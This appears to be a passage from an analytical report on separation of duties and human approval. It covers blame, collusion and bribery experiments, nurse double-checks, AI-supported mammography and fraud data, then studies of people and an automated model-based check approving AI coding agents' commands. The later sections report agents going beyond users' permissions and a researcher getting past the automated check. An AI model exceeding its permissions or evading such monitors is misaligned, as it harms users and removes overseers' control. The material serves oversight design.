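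One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots received much of the criticism. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency, when the speed sensors had failed.

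Case histories can't show how often this happens. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea by asking people to judge imaginary crashes of cars with a human driver and an automated one. When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. So the nearest human does not automatically take the blame, but someone who approved a harmful request will nearly always seem to have made a mistake too.

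Naming an outcome owner can reduce this problem if the owner had real control. Suppose the head of infrastructure decided which credentials the agent received and how many requests each administrator had to review. Naming her as the owner moves some of the blame from the administrator to a person who could have prevented the failure. If the company instead names the administrator because he approved the deletion, it has only decided in advance who will take the blame. A useful test is whether the owner could have revoked the agent's credentials the week before the failure without asking anyone's permission.

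People may blame the approver even when the owner could have prevented the outcome. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers knew that A could have guaranteed a fair split, yet they took three times as many points from B as from A. In a version where A could get the unfair split only by delegating, receivers took just 1.53 points from A when B chose it. Customers and colleagues may still blame the administrator, regardless of the company's documents.

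The company controls its own disciplinary process, so it could promise never to discipline approvers, as Li and Schnedler's model would require. But that would remove one reason for approvers to read the requests. A promise not to discipline approvers who checked what the company told them to check would fit the crumple-zone problem better. Those who didn't would still face ordinary discipline.

The owner should probably also explain the failure in person. In the experiment in *Shifting Blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients about an unfair decision. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision-makers tended to give reasons, and recipients seem to have read the regret as an attempt to shift blame.

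### Matching dice

Dividing duties is supposed to keep people honest because a thief then needs an accomplice. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested how easily two strangers become accomplices. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the result. The second player saw that report, then did the same. If the two reported numbers matched, each player received that number in euros; otherwise, neither got anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

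Honest players would match in 16.7 per cent of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5 per cent. People who played both parts alone also cheated, but less, reporting matches in 55 per cent of rounds. The first players lied too, reporting an average number of 5.02 when honest reports would average 3.5.

The players could not talk to each other. All five second players whose partner claimed a six in every round reported a match every time, compared with five of the other 15. In one pair, after several rounds of matching fours, the second player reported a six when the first reported a four. This cost both players that round's money, but it was probably a hint that they could be claiming more. In Tirole's model of collusion, the worker and the supervisor secretly agree on a price for silence, but these players colluded without an explicit agreement.

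Cheating fell when the second player received a fixed €1 per round whether or not the numbers matched. The pairs still reported matches in about 42 per cent of rounds, far above chance, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Fixing the first player's pay had almost the same effect, although only the second player could complete a match.

This suggests that an approver's pay should not depend on whether the agent's work goes ahead. If a company gives a developer and an approver a joint bonus for finishing the clean-up by Friday, they are in the same position as the pairs with matching rewards. Holmstrom's remedy for shirking, a bonus that everyone loses after a failure, has a similar side effect. It gives the whole team a reason to avoid losing the database, but also a reason to hide the loss together if it happens.

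Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison in Britain with similar results. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) ran an independent replication, reported in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. An online catalogue of replications, FORRT's *The collaborative roots of corruption*, lists its outcome as mixed. That rating is based only on the abstract, which stresses the importance of context, so it is a reason for some caution about the exact size of the effect.

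The dice game is also a poor model of review in one respect, because the second player never saw the first player's die and so could not have exposed a lie. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments, covering 10,923 participants. Only five of those treatments let a second person see what the first had rolled before deciding whether to back the report. An approver who can read the agent's log has more power to object than most of these participants had, and more to explain afterwards.

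### Two officials and one bribe

Bribery experiments come closer to testing the four-eyes rule, because they give each official a veto. In Schickora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), 192 people in Munich played a ten-round game. A "firm" could send money to an "official", who could then do the firm a favour. The favour cost the official a little, earned the firm much more and took an even larger sum from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders.

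In some groups, two officials had to decide together, first voting separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's vote and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, a single objection blocked the deal.

Corruption rose when a second official could also veto the deal, although the second veto should have reduced it if the officials had decided independently. Single officials completed corrupt deals in 25 per cent of possible cases. Pairs did so in 47 per cent when each received the full bribe and in 42 per cent when they had to split it.

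The voting records help explain why. When the two officials disagreed at first, the deal still went through 73 per cent of the time with full bribes and 53 per cent with split ones, even though the objector could have held out. Only about 12 per cent of the messages mentioned the harm to others, and many more were about how to keep receiving bribes.

In their first votes, both officials favoured the corrupt deal in only 24 per cent of cases with full bribes and 22 per cent with split ones. If those votes had been final, the pairs would have been about as corrupt as one official. Most of the extra corruption therefore came from the chance to reconsider, though people might have voted differently if they had known they couldn't change their votes.

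Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, except among German women, who were less corrupt in groups. These groups, too, could talk. The study's data file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), describes a sample of 504 students.

A small student project by Horten (2018), *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, isolated the role of talking. It is weak evidence, since its 177 participants played for snacks. Without a chat, each official accepted about 50 per cent of bribes, and both accepted in 25 per cent of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With a 30-second chat, each official accepted 52 per cent, but both accepted in 41 per cent of cases. The chat barely changed how often individuals accepted bribes,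 but it made the two officials agree more often, on refusals as well as bribes. When one refusal is enough to block a deal, more agreement helps the briber.

Horten also describes an experiment that applied the four-eyes rule to would-be bribers instead, requiring two of them to agree without talking. In that experiment the rule did reduce bribes, but only when people played repeatedly.

Discussion lets two honest administrators share evidence, but it also lets two who share an interest in approving talk each other out of an objection. Schickora's officials voted separately before they talked, so separate first votes are not enough to prevent this. A company could let administrators change an approval to a refusal after discussion, but require a third person before they change a refusal to an approval.

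### Changing partners and adding a monitor

Corrupt partners need to trust each other, so rotating staff may reduce corruption. In Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, randomly re-matching bribers and officials every round reduced both bribes and the harmful decisions that followed from them. A later comparison, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials paired with strangers more often kept the bribe without returning the favour. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour, so they could not keep a bribe without doing so. Rotation did not change how many of the firms in that study offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer.

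Letting people choose their partners has the opposite danger. In *Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018), 372 people played a version of the dice game in which the researchers could detect each lie and false matches reduced a donation to charity. Some players could change partners after every three rounds. Dishonest players looked for partners who would also lie. Honest players didn't lie themselves, but they tended to stay with liars and profit from them.

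A developer who can choose which administrator reviews the agent's requests may end up with the most obliging one, and an honest administrator who shares the team's bonus may not complain. Random assignment from a pool of approvers would prevent this, but some requests would go to somebody who doesn't know the system. A company with only two administrators can't usefully rotate them.

All these games involved small sums, anonymous partners and at most an hour or two of play. Most carried no realistic risk of punishment, whereas an administrator who helps to conceal altered payments could lose their career or go to prison. Leib and colleagues found less joint lying in field studies than in laboratories, and less when it harmed a third party, so the laboratory rates probably overstate how often ordinary staff would lie together. But they also found more lying when the rewards were larger and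 as a task went on. Weisel and Shalvi saw no change when they doubled the payoffs, but that added only a few euros, which is weak evidence of what somebody would do for a large bonus. Colleagues who have worked together for years also have far more opportunity to build trust than strangers do in 20 rounds. The differences between arrangements are more likely to carry over to real workplaces than the percentages are.

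*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for splitting roles. In its experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, bribery fell substantially when the game included a separate monitor who might detect, report and punish it, because people expected the monitor to expose them. Schickora's second official, by contrast, had to agree to the deal and shared in the proceeds. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the separate monitor would be a reviewer outside the project, with no stake in its deadline, who reads the log and can report both the developer and the approver.

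## Records from hospitals, cancer screening and fraud investigations

Hospitals, screening programmes and finance departments have split checking among several people for decades. Their records show what trained staff do when the work is routine and mistakes have real consequences. These records are harder to interpret than experiments, because staff often decide when to check carefully, and nobody can count the errors that everyone missed.

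### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check risky medicines before a patient receives them. A nurse who has drawn up insulin, for instance, calls a colleague to compare the drug, the dose and the patient with the prescription. This is a redundant check, and either nurse can stop the dose.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the studies published up to October 2018. They found 13, rated three as good, and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say whether double checking reduces errors. Only one of the three good studies found a significant benefit. Observers in that study watched nurses give 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, and the odds of an error were 56 per cent lower with a double check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

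Some of the weaker studies used methods that favoured double checking. In a trial of insulin injections, researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports when two nurses checked, but from patients' records when one did. People report only some of their mistakes, so the double-checked injections would have looked safer even if they weren't. A larger Australian trial from 1992 covered 129,234 doses and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 with two nurses and 2.98 with one. If that difference is real, two nurses would have to check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. But this trial also relied partly on voluntary reports, and errors fell on every ward during the trial.

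The most dramatic result came from a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. A third of the pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of the others. All of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of the others. By the formula for independent checkers, a second nurse should have raised the rates from 9 and 54 per cent to only about 17 and 79 per cent, so something else may have helped. The double-check group handled insulin and the other group a sedative, and Koyama and colleagues point out that nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not they have to double-check it.

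### What nurses do when the rule says "independent"

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from a children's hospital in Sydney, where Johanna Westbrook's team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70 per cent of those doses. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that only about 1 per cent of those checks were independent. In 93 per cent, the nurses shared information as they went, which researchers call a primed check. If the first nurse says "this is five milligrams of morphine", the second tends to look for a five and find it.

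Primed checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Where the hospital required a double check, the observers counted about 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did one and 71 when they didn't. (These rates are high because they include departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses.) The unchecked doses were a small group, and nurses may have skipped the check when a dose looked safe, which would make double checking seem less useful than it is. The researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, but couldn't adjust for whether a dose looked safe to the nurse.

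Optional checks had better results. When nurses asked for a second check that the policy left optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they worked alone. Perhaps nurses who ask for a check have a specific doubt, and their colleagues look harder because of it. The doses that nurses chose to check may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't record.

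Nurses have practical reasons for turning an independent check into a primed one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check isn't needed all hinder double-checking. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, quotes a nurse on an unchanged prescription: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". On these wards, two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and a primed check was the quickest way to get the second signature.

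Nurses may be skipping double checks on the steps that most need them. In a British children's hospital, observers of 2,000 doses found that nurses double-checked most steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. Under pressure, even checking the right step may not be enough. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient, although nurses had checked the incorrect step in 14 cases.

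A company that requires two administrators to approve an AI agent's riskiest actions could easily end up with primed checks. If the agent's request describes a storage volume as unused, it primes both administrators to approve. A colleague who says "it's only the test volume, can you click yes?" primes the second one further, yet the log would still show two approvals. The checks would be more independent if each administrator looked up when a program last used the volume and entered the answer before seeing the agent's description.

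### Independent checks, tested at last

Westbrook's team then tested independent double-checking, which the Sydney nurses had rarely done. In the randomised trial reported in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026), 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated medicines with planted errors. The nurses checked alone in one part of the session and independently in pairs in the other.

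| | One nurse | Independent pair | Expected if each partner did as well as a nurse alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

The first two columns give the share of planted errors caught, and the last gives the formula's prediction for independent checkers. Overall, the pairs achieved about half the gain that the formula predicts. Experienced nurses came close to the prediction. Working in pairs made no significant difference for less experienced nurses, although the formula predicts a large improvement.

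Social loafing explains part of the shortfall. Less experienced nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. This conflicts with the result of the Berlin mammogram task, in which people doing blind checks worked as hard as people working alone. The Berlin participants had strangers for partners, whereas a junior nurse might know that a capable colleague would check the dose next. The two nurses may also have missed the same errors, because both found them hard to see.

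Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. In support, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. Patients depend on the pair's combined performance, but this figure seems to describe each nurse's own, since the pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone.

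The stronger argument against mandatory checks is the time they take. In the Sydney hospital, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. In the trial, independent checking added about five minutes per set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly said it wasn't feasible on a busy ward. If a hospital insists on independent checks for everything, its nurses will probably do primed checks instead.

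*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) compared periods before and after a children's unit at an American hospital dropped most of its mandatory double checks, keeping them for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. Error rates and harm to patients did not differ between the periods. The study followed 4,417 children over 40 months, according to Westbrook. That sample is large enough to detect a change in common errors but too small to detect a change in the rare fatal overdoses that many defenders of double checks have in mind. Other changes in the unit could also have hidden a small effect.

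ECRI's *Independent double checks*, published by an American patient-safety organisation, supports double checking provided hospitals use it judiciously and carry it out properly. Both ECRI and Westbrook would have nurses make fewer checks, but they disagree about whether hospitals should still require some. A five-year British programme funded by NIHR (2025), the National Institute for Health and Care Research, may provide better evidence. It will test whether hospitals can reduce double checking without increasing harm, and it includes a trial comparing groups of staff who make the change with groups still waiting to. The trial is still some way off, as the protocol for the feasibility study that precedes it, Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS's *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026), dates only from June.

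### Two radiologists, one mammogram

The reviewers in breast screening are more plausibly independent. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany and many other countries, two radiologists separately read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and a meeting or an arbitrator may settle disagreements. Radiologists read hundreds of these images each week, and most show no cancer. In this respect, double reading resembles approving an agent's requests more closely than the laboratory tasks do.

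The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over most of the second reader's work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists as they read. About 90 per cent of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

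The trial's latest publication is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The table gives the results from this and an earlier analysis of the full trial, as summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

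| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44.2 per cent. Nearly all of that came from using one reader instead of two for most mammograms. If two people read 10 mammograms in every 100 and one person reads the other 90, the total falls by 45 per cent, from 200 readings to 110.

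Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, rose even though most women had one human reader instead of two. The rate of interval cancers, which counts misses that later came to light, is a more cautious test. It was 12 per cent lower with AI support, but the margin of error runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore largely rules out a big increase in missed cancers but doesn't prove a decrease.

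The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a harmless cancer leads to needless treatment, much as an overly cautious approver blocks a harmless action. Sánchez notes that the researchers did not set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

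MASAI also had no group with one radiologist and no AI, so it can't show how much the second radiologist had been contributing. It does show that one reader with this software, plus a second reader for the riskiest tenth, did at least as well as two readers for everyone. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists worked more independently of the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that they did not see the AI's results. One radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as the standard pair of radiologists, and so did AI alone, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. When the software is that good, the choice between one human reader and two affects the number of cancers found less than the choice of software does.

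These results don't necessarily contradict the flight simulation in which crews and individuals alike followed an automated aid's mistakes. An aid can raise the overall catch rate while making people worse at catching what it misses, as the circuit-board robot may have done. Sánchez describes smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or overlooked a cancer. Doctors' skills may also fade. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors who had got used to AI found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4 per cent before its introduction. Although this was a simple before-and-after comparison, it is a reason to worry about relying on a single human reader for many years.

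Cancers can also be missed when the software wrongly scores them as low-risk, because a second radiologist reads only the high-risk cases. In Norwegian screening data, the software version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening and 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the others.

A company could copy this design by sending the riskiest tenth of an agent's requests to two administrators and the rest to one. The analogy is weakest in how requests are scored and how mistakes are discovered. The screening software scores an image that an X-ray machine produced, whereas a program that scores an agent's requests may have to rely on the agent's own description of them. Swedish researchers can count interval cancers because women eventually fall ill and see a doctor, but a company may never learn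 that an approved action leaked a file.

### Counting the thieves

Nurses and radiologists mostly guard against honest mistakes. Segregation of duties is also meant to guard against dishonest people, and fraud investigators have records of what happens when those people succeed for a while.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, is probably the largest collection of such cases. It covers 2,402 cases in which people stole from or cheated the organisations they worked for. The cases come from a survey that asked each examiner about the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

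| People who took part | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half of the frauds involved accomplices, and the median loss was nearly six times as high when three or more people took part as when one person acted alone. ACFE suggests that groups can steal more partly because they can work together to get around controls. A reader might conclude that separating duties does little good, since thieves recruit whoever they need.

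The figures can't support that conclusion, because they leave out every fraud that separate duties prevented. Suppose 100 clerks would each steal $50,000 if they could do it alone. Without separation, investigators eventually find 100 one-person frauds, which cost $5 million in total. With duties separated, 90 clerks give up, and the other 10 find accomplices and steal $300,000 each. Investigators now find only large frauds by groups, and the typical loss is six times higher, but there are 90 per cent fewer frauds and total losses have fallen to $3 million.

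The data also exclude undetected frauds. A lone thief who controls every step may be the hardest to catch, in which case one-person frauds are more common, and perhaps larger, than the table shows. The smallest frauds are probably missing too, because examiners described only their largest case.

Even among detected cases, the size of the theft may determine the number of people involved, rather than the reverse. Organisations usually have more people guarding a million dollars than petty cash, so a large theft needs more help. Accomplices also want a share. Split three ways, $324,000 gives each person $108,000, about twice what the typical lone thief takes. Seniority may matter too, since the median loss was $475,000 when the main perpetrator was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. A senior manager can steal more and has more subordinates to recruit.

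Many of the accomplices were outsiders, whom internal separation of duties doesn't cover. Examiners named other employees as accomplices in 48 per cent of cases, suppliers in 29 per cent and customers in 11 per cent. Median losses were higher when the accomplice was a supplier ($240,000) or a customer ($372,000) than when it was another employee ($200,000). When a purchasing manager takes kickbacks from a supplier, the order, delivery and invoice may all be genuine but the price inflated, so the clerk and the treasurer can do their jobs perfectly and still pay the invoice.

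Measuring the effect of segregation of duties would require counting the frauds in similar organisations with and without it. ACFE compares frauds at organisations with and without each of 18 other controls, some of which involve a second person. Frauds lasted a median of 10 months in organisations where managers regularly reviewed the work, compared with 18 months elsewhere. The median was 8 months in organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays and 12 months in those without, which fits the laboratory finding that changing partners disrupts bribery. But organisations that use these controls tend to differ in other ways, such as size. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 32 per cent had job rotation or compulsory holidays, compared with 8 per cent of smaller ones.

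Examiners also named the main weakness behind each fraud. In 33 per cent of cases it was a lack of controls, and in 19 per cent it was people overriding existing controls. The second figure supports GAO's warning about management override.

More encouragingly, tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, far more than any other method, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees. So diffusion of responsibility does not keep everyone quiet, although we can't tell from the records how many people knew and said nothing. The typical fraud still lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

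In 12 per cent of cases, the perpetrator had shown what ACFE calls "control issues, unwillingness to share duties". Those frauds lasted a median of at least 18 months, as did frauds by people who refused to take holidays. Accountants would expect this, because a theft may come to light when somebody else takes over the work. But the examiners were judging in hindsight, and possessiveness about the accounts looks more suspicious once a fraud has been discovered.

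## Measurements of people approving the actions of AI agents

Most measurements of people approving AI agents' actions come from programming, where agents ask for permission many times a day and software records every answer. The largest set concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

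That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect approver would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 3 in 100 were harmful. But the same company's users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to say no.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. By June 2026 almost half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up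 on reviewing what their agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

### One dangerous command per session

Approval rates can't show how many harmful actions people catch, because nobody knows how many of the requests were harmful. To measure how many people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

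Anthropic compared human approval with its automated check, a language model that reads proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the automated check stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

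Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures showing the decline compare different people at different points. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every routine request uses up attention that a dangerous one will need. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The results also call for caution because Anthropic was assessing its own product, which it was about to make the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer with customers' bookings at stake would probably look harder. Anthropic gives no rate of wrongly blocked actions for the study, so it compares the two kinds of checker on only one of the measures that matter. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees'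 agents, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions.

The check does worse when the danger is less obvious. The earlier test also included 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

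Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested the check on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. It missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because it didn't examine edits to files inside the project, but it also missed 70 per cent of the bad actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues used a version from the spring and stress that their tasks were unlike ordinary use. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside security researcher got past a newer version in August in most of a handful of attempts. An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned had recorded no successes in 720 attempts. The 89 per cent is therefore best read as a catch rate for obvious dangers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production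 systems.

### Where the two checkers overlap

Anthropic also reports how often one checker stopped a command that the other let through, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 14.6 per cent of the commands that the automated check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2 per cent of those it let through (6 of 116). If either a person or the check could stop a command, the pair would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent. If their misses had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116, and the pair would have caught about 953. So people and the check tend to miss the same commands, perhaps because some commands look harmless from their text alone.

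The person adds so little mainly because the testers stopped few commands of any kind, and less because of this overlap. Even if the misses had been unrelated, the testers would have contributed only 16 extra catches.

Who makes the final decision matters much more. If the person could overrule the check, and people behaved as they did in the study, only the 137 commands that both rejected would stay blocked, a catch rate of 13 per cent. Real users would presumably be more careful with a command that a program had already blocked, but an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests they might not be much more careful.

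Yan had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who judged every action approved 40 per cent of the seven. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and sent them only 10, including all seven that went too far. This group approved 46 per cent of the seven, so the model and the people together stopped only 54 per cent.

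Some of those approvals were reasonable. More than 80 per cent of people in both groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The prompts in both groups used the same neutral wording, and an explicit warning might have worked better. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement Yan tested, including a third that blocked fewer of the seven actions than the other two. Like the operators of the Berlin chemical plant, they were poor judges of their own oversight.

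None of these studies had two people approve the same action, so the effect of a second human approver can only be estimated. If approvers caught problems independently, two people who each catch 13.6 per cent would together catch about 25 per cent, and it would take 16 people to match the automated check. These estimates are probably optimistic, because two people reading the same prompt probably share at least as many blind spots as a person and a program do, and each may also rely on the other.

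Two tired approvers who each catch 5 per cent would together catch about 10 per cent, which is less than one fresh approver catches alone. If fatigue caused the decline in Anthropic's study, a company with two administrators would do better to have them take turns than to have both approve requests all afternoon.

### Giving the second checker something else to read

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why having more people read the same command may not help. An agent proposes a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The command runs instructions stored in the project, so it deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Ten approvers who read only the command could not tell the two cases apart.

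Wu and colleagues run each command in a sealed environment first, then give an automated approver a short report of what changed. They tested this method on tasks in which the command started a harmful tool. Harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8 per cent of tasks, compared with at least 35.3 per cent under six existing systems. The approver wrongly blocked 1 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. All the approvers in these tests were programs, but a human approver could use the same report.

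Some evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing more than the command. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. In one example, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is unremarkable.

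| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

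Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Reviewers also took twice as long as they did with the short description and turned down slightly more harmless requests.

### Approving plans instead of commands

These results help explain why it might be better to ask people to approve a plan than a single command. A plan shows the steps together, along with their purpose. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people read plans and form opinions about them. It doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem.

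Plans may be especially suitable for a separate approver to review. Someone who hasn't followed the agent's work needs time to understand each command, while the agent waits. At 33 seconds per decision, approving 100 commands a day would take 55 minutes and interrupt the approver 100 times. Reading three plans for five minutes each would take 15 minutes. A database administrator who saw the storage clean-up plan could ask, before the agent chose a volume to delete, how it would check that a volume was unused.

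After people approve a plan, the agent may not do what the plan led them to expect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Approving a sensible plan doesn't stop the agent from misidentifying a volume later, so a company would still need a separate check before irreversible steps, or credentials that keep the agent within the plan.

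Somebody would also need to watch the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic research in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than other users, but also interrupted their agents more often. These users had partly moved from approving actions to watching the agent. An administrator could therefore approve the plan, while the developer who wants the clean-up watches the agent and stops it if necessary. Nobody seems to have compared this with leaving both jobs to the developer.

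### One user with several jobs

Anthropic's testers had to code and guard against the agent at the same time, which Mitchell and colleagues regard as normal for people who use agents. To do both jobs properly, users must keep the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions in mind, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that existing interfaces give little help with that.

They expect the problem to get worse with time. People who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it, and so become less able to judge whether the agent has done it well. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers count users' approvals as successes when training agents, careless approvals could reward agents for writing requests that are easy to approve without checking carefully.

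The two jobs can also conflict. *Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests that someone who delegates a task to an agent stops asking "Is this safe?" and starts asking "Is this done?" Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose role separation, meaning that an overseer should not benefit when the agent's output is approved. They also suggest sharing long tasks out in shifts, adding a second reviewer for consequential actions, and planting known errors to see whether overseers still notice them. They acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance.

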